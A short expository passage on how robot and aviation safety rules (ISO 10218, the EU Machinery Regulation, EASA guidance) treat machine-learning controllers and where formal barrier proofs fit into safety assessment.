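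Safety rules mostly concern the machine's behaviour, not the slopes of its controller. The binding formulas in the robot standard ISO 10218 are about speed and distance. Under the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, control systems with self-evolving behaviour must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A barrier proof that includes the dynamics could support such an assessment, but a slope bound would be only one step in a longer argument. In aviation, the European regulator EASA asks in its 2024 guidance for verification of both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft.
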